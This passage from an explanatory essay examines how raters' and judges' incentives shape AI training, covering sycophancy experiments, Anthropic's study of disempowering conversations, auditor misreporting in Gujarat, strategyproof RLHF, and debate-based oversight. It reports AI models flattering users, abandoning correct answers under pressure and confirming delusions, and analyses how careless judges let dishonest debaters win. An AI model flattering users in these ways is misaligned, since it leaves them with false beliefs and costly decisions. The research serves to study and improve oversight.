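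The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or did not. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

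The table shows how an agreeing reply changed participants' answers, compared with a disagreeing one. All the figures are points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined quarrel, varying tone | Imagined quarrel, varying source | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
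| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own quarrel with an AI had a stake in good advice, since bad advice could cause them to lose a friend. They still rated the AI that agreed with them more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

All the effects were smaller in the third experiment, which might mean that a stake made people a little more critical. But participants in that experiment also had a whole conversation instead of one reply, and they already had a settled view of their own quarrel. The margins of error for the quality ratings overlap, too. To isolate the effect of the stake, the researchers would have had to give the same conversations to people not involved in the quarrels.

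It is also hard to say how many of the ratings in the third experiment were wrong, because only the participant had described the quarrel, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined quarrels give clearer evidence, because the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and participants still preferred the reply that said otherwise.

The models' style may explain why people did not notice the bias. According to a news article about the research (Stanford, 2026), the models rarely told users they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. One user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Participants often described models that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment,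 participants who considered the source more objective were also more affected by its agreement.

Critics have questioned the experiments' comparison groups. Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so people may have rated the disapproving AI low more because they disliked being told off than because they liked flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that without a group that used no AI, the experiments cannot show whether consulting one leaves people worse off than deciding alone.

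Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University, raised another objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. As quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments may poorly reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Meng also warns that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

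Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their results on how often models agree also held when they replaced the forum's judgements with those of online workers. To assess whether an AI was too kind to a user, they used a baseline of people "with no personal stake in the conflict".

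This choice makes sense for a quarrel, because the user wants to be told she is right but also needs to know if she is wrong, and a disinterested judge considers only that need. It would make less sense for the engineer's database script, because the engineer gains nothing from being told that a broken script works.

Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic does not seem to protect them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared four conditions in a chat about a personal dispute, with a target of 2,800 participants. One had no label, one had a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and two had banners warning that it was sycophantic. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A warned user might therefore rate the chatbot more sceptically and still follow its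 advice.

### How much agreement do users want?

Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that users like an agreeable assistant but do not reward unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions. One set told the model to put accuracy before agreement, two told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth did not specify its manner.

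The researchers first tested how often each version was right after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The accurate version was right at the end of 81.9% of the conversations, the ordinary version at the end of 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version at the end of 8.7%. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on questions asked without pressure, so they knew about the same amount.

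Another 200 people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version lowest. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and its average trust score was 3.73, compared with 4.26. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, so participants gave no sign of noticing that the sycophantic one would abandon almost any correct answer.

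However, users did not necessarily prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer for the AI to defend. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, which participants may have disliked. And participants had little at stake, because they were paid to discuss subjects the researchers had chosen.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had more reason to want good advice. The researchers gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum or estimate a tax bill, and 24 of the 30 involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

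Both chatbots were sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary one supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Yet the ordinary chatbot moved people who leaned in opposite directions about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect on the distance between them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, so they still learn something from the advice.

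Participants correctly rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower, but only slightly. They found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. They distinguished more clearly between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, rating the newer model 0.18 points more useful and choosing it again 5.6 percentage points more often.

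In both experiments, sycophancy beyond the ordinary level raised users' satisfaction little or not at all, so the results don't show that money made these users better judges than the ones who discussed a four-day week. Neither experiment varied the size of the stake. Only Naveed and Fain tested an assistant that was much *less* agreeable than usual, and only in that test did the more accurate version get clearly lower ratings. Together, the experiments suggest that approval ratings would do little to make today's models more flattering, but that ratings could fall if a developer tried to remove the flattery already there.

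### When users find out

People in these experiments gave their ratings right after a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what people say and click when they use Anthropic's assistant Claude in their own lives. They wanted to know how often conversations are potentially disempowering, meaning that they might undermine a person's judgement by leading her to false beliefs, taking over her moral judgements, or making personal decisions for her.

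A model graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In the most common kind of severe case, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were more frequent, especially when people talked about relationships. False beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation, which users mostly asked for, with questions such as "am I wrong?".

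The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message Claude wrote for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The share of thumbs-ups fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that were not theirs. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, even if they had apparently acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money and still believed what Claude had told them.

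The low ratings from users with regrets are not very surprising, because Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful actions and judgements by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The study also compared different conversations, so it does not show that the same users clicked thumbs-up and later changed their minds. Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and probably rate the best and worst conversations most often.

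A stake can correct a rating only if the user suffers a loss, recognises it as a loss, traces it to the assistant's answer, and returns to say so. Someone who sends an AI-written message to her sister and gets an angry reply within the hour may do all of this. A man who wrongly comes to believe that his colleagues are spying on him is badly harmed by the belief, but while he holds it, he thinks the assistant told him the truth. A larger stake would not change his rating, because he doesn't know that he has lost anything.

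Many harms will also go unreported because the user never returns. Suppose that 100 people receive flattering but bad advice. Ten rate it at once, eight with a thumbs-up and two with a thumbs-down. The advice later goes visibly wrong for 30 people. Half of them blame the assistant, and one in five of those returns to click thumbs-down, which adds three clicks. The developer sees eight thumbs-ups and five thumbs-downs. If all 30 had blamed the assistant and returned to rate it, the developer would have seen 32 thumbs-downs. Asking for hindsight feedback can reduce this problem, but only where users can recognise the consequences of an answer.

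A developer can also dilute users' ratings with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model lacked the preference that appeared in users' clicks but did not counteract it.

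### What a thumbs-down is worth

User ratings are still useful. OpenAI blamed them for part of the GPT-4o failure, but wrote in the same account that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A user knows what she asked for and why, so she is well placed to report an answer that ignored her instructions, code that crashes or a summary of the wrong document. She needs no special training to see such failures, and she has no reason to excuse them. Her stake also helps, because a failure that wastes her evening may annoy her enough to click thumbs-down.

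Users' feedback seems to contain many complaints of this kind. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, people may send less feedback about basic failures of ability, which would make other problems more prominent in the conversations they rate. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, which also shows that users can notice when one model is more useful than another.

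A developer can learn more from thumbs-downs than from thumbs-ups. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are good, 50 have a flaw visible to the user and 50 have a hidden flaw. Users click thumbs-down on 20% of the answers with visible flaws and, perhaps by accident or because of a bad mood, on 1% of the rest. They click thumbs-up on 1% of the answers with visible flaws and on 5% of the rest.

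| Answers | Number | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 9 | 45 |
| Visible flaw | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Hidden flaw | 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

An answer has a 10% chance of being flawed before anyone rates it. A thumbs-down raises that chance to 54%, while a thumbs-up lowers it only to 6%, because users can like an answer without seeing its flaws. Almost all the flaws that thumbs-downs reveal are visible ones, so a developer who trained on these ratings would fix the crashes but not the skipped customers, and might even reinforce hidden flaws that make an answer look better.

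A thumbs-down is also weaker evidence of a flaw when users dislike being corrected. Suppose that 100 of the 900 good answers tell the user that she is mistaken, and that users click thumbs-down on 10% of these. The chance that an answer with a thumbs-down is flawed then falls from 54% to 37%. A model trained on these ratings would learn to stop correcting people.

A thumbs-down is therefore better evidence of a bad response when the user's database script failed than when the user asked about a quarrel with a friend. A developer can tell the two cases apart by reading the conversation, which Claude's users share with Anthropic when they submit a rating. If the developer adds the rating directly to a reward, the reward reflects only that the user was displeased.

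## When does a stake bias the verdict or reward misreporting?

Most people who give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer probably mean it. When a manager with a Friday deadline approves a faulty script, he may be lying, or the deadline may have biased his judgment. The approval looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. His employer can deter lies by checking some of his verdicts and penalising false ones. If he believes what he reports, the threat of a penalty may change little, because he doesn't know which of his verdicts are wrong.

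### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

Some of the best evidence on a stake in acceptance comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm is supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water, and report the results to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the firm, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a client.

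*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, run with the regulator. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

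Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

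Many auditors were probably not measuring at all, since careless measurement would not produce so many readings just below the limit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than documenting a very low one.

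The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, auditors under the new system still put 39% of readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

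Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. This is a large change, since a tenth of a standard deviation is about two-thirds of the legal limit for one common measure of water pollution. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This may be because the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings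 were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. There is some separate evidence that accuracy pay had an effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other to work. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

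Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest when the borrower pays for the rating. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies that issued the debt and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A habit of leniency at one agency would not by itself explain this pattern, though companies that bring in more business may also differ in other ways. Investors aren't neutral either, since someone who already owns a bond can lose money if its rating falls.

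### Believing what pays

A stake can change what people believe as well as what they report. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, found this in an experiment with 145 Oxford students, who looked at 12 charts of past wheat prices and forecast each price at a later date. Mayraz randomly assigned them to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, or "Bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Their forecasts could not affect the price. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to forecast what they expected.

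Farmers forecast an average price of £10,118 and Bakers £9,728. The £390 difference is only about 3% of the range of possible prices, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016).

Lying does not explain the difference well. The students had nobody to persuade, and a dishonest forecast would cost them part of the bonus. A cautious Farmer had a reason to forecast too *low*, because she would then collect the bonus if her wheat sold badly. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 students admitted that they had not always reported their best guess. When Mayraz's 2011 version of *Wishful Thinking* left them out, the difference rose to £452, as it should if some of them had been insuring themselves in this way. The difference was also larger among students who believed that market prices are predictable, which suggests that it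 did not come from students who thought forecasting was hopeless and simply wrote down a price they would like.

Paying more for accuracy did not reduce the bias. The difference between Farmers and Bakers was £206 when the maximum bonus was £1, £461 when it was £2 and £662 when it was £5. These estimates are imprecise, and the apparent increase could be chance. They are still hard to reconcile with the well-known economic theory that people choose pleasant beliefs and give them up when holding them loses too much money. Under that theory, a bonus five times as large should have cut the bias to a fifth.

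Mayraz instead treats wishful thinking as a flaw in judgement that people do not choose. Let p(ω) be the probability that a person would give to an outcome ω if she didn't care about it, and r(ω) what she gains if it happens. She then behaves as if its probability were proportional to

p(ω) · e^(ψ·r(ω))

where ψ measures how prone she is to wishful thinking. The formula for ideal RLHF training has the same form, with a reward in place of the person's gain. A stake therefore multiplies the odds of a welcome outcome by a fixed factor. Suppose that the factor is 2 for the manager with the Friday deadline. If a neutral reader of the script would think it 60% likely to be sound, the manager thinks it 75% likely. If the evidence is so bad that a neutral reader would give it only a 2% chance, the manager gives it about 4% and still rejects it. The bias thus matters most when the evidence is unclear.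 The experiment fits this prediction, since the difference between Farmers and Bakers was £579 on the charts where students were least confident and £200 on the others.

Paying for accuracy may work better when effort can improve accuracy. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues) reports four experiments in which 1,116 people tried to recognise patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at identifying the patterns that threatened them, especially when the images were ambiguous. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced this bias only in tasks where accuracy depended on mental effort.

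This may also be why accuracy pay seemed to help in Gujarat and not in Oxford. An auditor could learn the truth by taking a measurement, but a student could not find out next season's wheat price, however hard he tried. The manager is closer to the auditor, because he can count the customers in both tables. Someone judging whether a new AI model would deceive its users in some future situation is closer to the student.

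### Should AI companies pay risk evaluators in shares?

Staff at AI companies, including those who judge whether new models are safe to release, receive much of their income in company shares. If an evaluator's warning delays a profitable model, her shares may lose value. Critics want companies to pay risk evaluators in cash, so that raising an alarm does not cost the evaluators a large part of their wealth.

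One argument for paying evaluators in shares is that a warning is more credible when it costs the evaluator money. An evaluator who loses nothing by raising an alarm might do so whenever she feels slightly uneasy, and managers might learn to ignore her. This argument is partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that an evaluator paid in shares stays silent unless she is very sure a model is dangerous.

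| | Paid in cash | Paid in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about a dangerous model | 90% | 50% |
| Warns about a safe model | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 33% | 74% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 1.4% | 5.4% |

Paying the evaluator in shares makes her warnings more informative but her silence less informative. If managers stop every release she warns about, paying her in cash is safer, because they stop 90% of the dangerous models instead of 50%, though they also hold up a fifth of the safe ones. But if managers act only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, they will ignore all her warnings if she is paid in cash, whereas they will still stop half of the dangerous models if she is paid in shares.

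The case for shares is therefore strongest in a company that does not take its evaluators seriously. Supporters of cash reply that a company should decide in advance how to respond to each level of risk, regardless of how much the evaluator sacrificed to report it. Supporters of shares answer that few companies do this, and that specifying every response beforehand is hard. They add that colleagues may be more willing to accept bad news from someone with the same pay and loyalties. Some people who take these arguments seriously still favour cash on balance, because they doubt that every evaluator would resist the temptation.

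Replacing shares with cash also raises practical objections. Doing so for all technical staff could cost a large company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although only a small fraction of them evaluate risk. If the company limited the change to evaluators, it would have to define who counts as one, which could make it harder for people to move in and out of the role.

Wishful thinking weakens the argument about credible warnings. That argument assumes that the evaluator knows how dangerous a model is and only has to decide whether to speak. If her shares also affect what she believes, some dangerous models will look safe to her, and she will approve them in good faith. This bias should be largest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is for a new model's risks. Nobody seems to have measured the bias in AI evaluators, and results from students forecasting wheat prices for a few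 pounds are weak evidence of how large it would be.

Paying evaluators in cash would not make them independent either. The auditors in Gujarat were paid in cash but misreported because the plants could replace them. An evaluator whose employer can dismiss her for an unwelcome verdict has a similar stake in accepting the output, even if she owns no shares.

Outside audits could avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. It is the first such state law in the US, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. How much the law achieves will depend on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their tests. Gujarat's auditors were also separate firms, and the regulator had to recertify their teams every two years. No firm could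 audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their results, the audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

### Raters who want to steer the model

An engineer who wants her AI assistant to ask permission before deleting anything has a reason to misreport, even if she gains nothing when a particular output is approved. If she thinks other users care less about this than she does, she can exaggerate her preference to offset their feedback.

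Suppose a developer asks three people how cautious the assistant should be, on a scale from 0 (never asks permission) to 10 (asks before every action). Ana wants 3, Ben wants 4 and the engineer wants 8. Each prefers a setting closer to their own ideal. If all three answer honestly and the developer takes the average, the setting is 5.

The engineer can do better by answering 10, which raises the average to 5.7. But Ana and Ben can exaggerate too. If all three keep adjusting their answers until nobody can gain by changing, they end up at 0, 2 and 10. The average is then 4, so the engineer is worse off than if everyone had been honest. The developer also gets a false picture of what people want, because two of them appear to want almost no caution and the third as much as possible.

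Now suppose the developer uses the median, the middle of the three answers. If everyone answers honestly, the setting is 4. If the engineer answers 10 instead of 8, the median is still 4. She can move it only by answering below 4, which would make the assistant even less cautious than she wants. Ana can't lower it by answering 0 instead of 3, and Ben already has the setting he wants. Nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others do. Economists call such a rule *strategyproof*.

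The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle. If the engineer wanted 10 instead of 8, perhaps because her company had once lost all its data, the setting would still be 4. The median can leave people less satisfied overall than the average would. If each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, and the engineer wants 8, total dissatisfaction is 17 at the median and 14 at the average of the honest answers.

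Raters in RLHF usually compare answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate. Under the usual reward model, a rater who values the more cautious of two answers one point more will choose it about 73% of the time. If she chooses it 95% of the time, the developer will infer a difference of about 2.9 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences like a *Borda count*, a voting system that gives an option points for every option ranked below it. A voter in a Borda count can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she likes the rival.

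A rater's stake in the trained model is usually too small to make her check its outputs carefully. But exaggerating takes no extra time, so even a tiny stake can lead her to misreport. Many raters presumably answer honestly anyway, out of habit or principle, or because exaggerating never occurs to them.

### The price of strategyproof training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model a group of raters who each compare pairs of outputs, and a developer who wants the behaviour that gives the raters the highest average satisfaction. A rater can answer honestly or as if she had different preferences. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can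 make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. She does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the outputs that no rater cares about, which lets her shift the model towards what she actually wants.

Strict strategyproofness can also lead to much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best possible behaviour. With ten raters, average satisfaction could be as low as a tenth of what was achievable. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one particular voter every time or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter fails badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options fails when nobody likes either. The median avoids this problem in the caution example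 only because the settings lie on a line and everyone prefers those nearer to their ideal.

To extend the median to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that works in four steps:

1. Use each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight she gives to each feature of an output, such as its caution or its length, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the range of medians that these margins of error allow.
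3. Score every possible way for the model to behave by using the least favourable medians in that range.
4. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

This method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median, so a rater may still gain by misreporting. The most she can gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, if her comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. Four times as many comparisons would therefore roughly halve that maximum.

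The loss in average satisfaction, compared with the best possible behaviour, is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

The first term arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks as the developer adds raters. The second comes from errors in the estimates and grows with more raters. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater also makes 16 times as many comparisons. With enough raters and enough comparisons from each, both terms approach zero.

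These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each rater's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature independently. In practice, an assistant that asks permission more often will also finish its work more slowly. When features are linked like this, taking the median of each one separately may no longer prevent raters from gaining by misreporting. A median also protects only against a minority, since a coordinated majority could move it wherever they liked. The theorems describe what raters could gain by misreporting but don't estimate how often real raters try it.

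### What is a rater's judgement for?

The engineer's thumbs-down is a misreport only if the developer wanted to know whether the script was sound. If the developer wanted to know how users would like the assistant to behave, it was a fair answer. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers often leave this purpose unclear, and distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

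In the *extension* model, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions is an example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters they favoured applicants who agreed with them on at least 75% of test cases. In the *evidence* model, raters help the developer learn a fact about the world or what a community thinks. In the *authority* model, raters have a right to decide how the system should behave, so the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it believes they are mistaken.

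Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. The table gives examples, and its last column applies the same distinctions to a rater's stake.

| Role of the rater | Example of a question | Effect of a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | A distraction, because the rater should answer as the developer would |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | A conflict of interest if the rater gains from one answer |
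| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song? | Harmless if raters are typical of the community and answer honestly |
| Authority | Should the assistant take a side on a disputed political question? | Possibly part of the reason to ask this rater |

For example, a drug company's employee should not judge whether an answer about the company's drug is correct, because she gains from one of the verdicts. But people who will have to live with an assistant's political behaviour have a better claim to decide what that behaviour should be than people who will never use the assistant. Like voters in an election, they can have a stake without being biased in the way a juror with a stake in a trial would be.

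However, a stake alone does not give a rater authority. Coyne suggests that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their ratings. People who click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are not such a sample, because they choose whether to vote.

The distinction is less clear for evidence, because people with a stake sometimes know more. Coyne notes that only people in a certain situation may be able to foresee how a decision would harm them. A disabled user may notice that an assistant's travel advice assumes everyone can climb stairs. Excluding her from the raters because of her stake would also lose her knowledge. A developer could instead ask her what is wrong with the advice and have someone else confirm her answer.

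The rater's role also determines which safeguards make sense. Golden questions suit raters who extend the developer's judgement or report facts, since there is a right answer to test them against. They would not suit raters with authority, because a developer that dismisses people for giving the wrong answer has kept the decision for itself. Coyne warns that a company might then advertise its model as reflecting the public's choices, and so appear to share responsibility for harms that remain its own. With raters who have authority, the main danger is that one person gains more than a fair share of the decision by exaggerating. A median or another strategyproof rule addresses that danger, but it won't correct a factual verdict if most raters have missed the flaw.

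Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgement on each quality, with different raters and rules for each. A developer could ask the engineer whether the script works and then whether the assistant should have asked before deleting the old table. She could then object to the unapproved deletion without marking down a script that works.

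## What do debate and recursive oversight assume about the judge's incentives?

An engineer can tell whether a short script works, but she would need help from other AI models to judge a whole new database system. Proposals for such help specify in detail what each model is rewarded for, but offer much less explanation of why the person making the final judgement would be careful.

### A debate about a holiday

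Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI models to argue against each other. A debate has four steps:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes winning behaviour more likely.

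Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose, because its opponent gains by exposing the lie. The debaters have directly opposed stakes, but the judge gains nothing by picking the right winner.

In one example, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues want the debate to continue until one model no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. They warn against stopping as soon as the judge feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali at the start and equally sure of Alaska after hearing about the passport.

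A judge who skims might stop reading at the passport problem and choose Alaska. The result is a worse holiday for somebody, but the effect on training matters more. If judges often stop at such objections, the models learn to raise ones that sound decisive, whether or not a good reply exists.

How much skimming a debate can tolerate depends on what skimmers tend to choose. Suppose the judge reads a share a of the debates carefully and skims the rest. She picks the honest model with probability h when she reads carefully and g when she skims. The honest model then wins with probability

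a·h + (1 − a)·g

Training favours honesty only if the honest model wins more than half of the debates. Suppose it wins 90% of the debates the judge reads carefully (h). If skimming amounts to guessing, it wins 50% of the debates she skims (g), and training favours honesty however rarely she reads carefully, though the models learn it slowly. If the false answer usually sounds better, g might be 30%, and training favours honesty only if she reads more than a third of the debates carefully. If she reads one in five carefully, the dishonest model wins 58% of the time.

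### A judge that never skims

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for debate that replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. They prove that, with perfect debaters, this judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. One model states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until, after about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test whether that number is prime. But the verdict depends entirely on that test, which an algorithm always runs but a person judging her fortieth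 debate of the day might skip.

The judge in the paper's only completed experiment was also a program, a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

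Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may believe whatever they want to hear or lose track of a long argument. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, improving the instructions and training people to judge, but none of these changes what a judge gains from being right.

The design also separates the judge from the user. Debates are necessary only during training. Afterwards, the model can simply give its opening answer to a user who may never see a debate, and the people who judged the training debates don't go on the holiday it recommends. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained to predict human verdicts to judge most debates. That model would learn from the human judges' shortcuts as well as their careful decisions.

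Debate could still reduce the stake a judge needs by making errors quicker to find. In the checking model, with a 10% error rate, a supervisor who bears a tenth of the loss doesn't check at all. If a debate lets her find errors five times as fast (k = 0.5 instead of 0.1), she checks for about three minutes and misses only 20% of them. A rater who bears none of the loss would still need some other reason to check, however clear the debate is.

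### Assistants that help to judge other assistants

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from a person who does have a stake in use. They consider one AI agent working for one user, who trains it with her own feedback. For tasks that she can't judge alone, they propose *recursive reward modelling*:

1. The user trains a first assistant on a task she can judge, such as summarising a plot.
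2. She trains a second assistant on a harder task, such as writing a novel, and the first assistant helps her judge the results.
3. The second assistant helps her judge a third, and so on.

The user cares about the final result, but many of her judgements concern assistants several steps away from it. Suppose the engineer would lose $1,000 if the new database system failed. Before approving it, she relies on one assistant's report about whether it preserves every record, and that assistant relies on another's summaries of the code. If an error at one level causes an error at the next 30% of the time, a faulty report costs her $300 on average and a faulty summary costs her $90. If her time is worth $1 a minute, and the 10% error rate and checking speed are the same as before, she would spend 23 minutes checking the system, 11 checking the report and none checking the summary.

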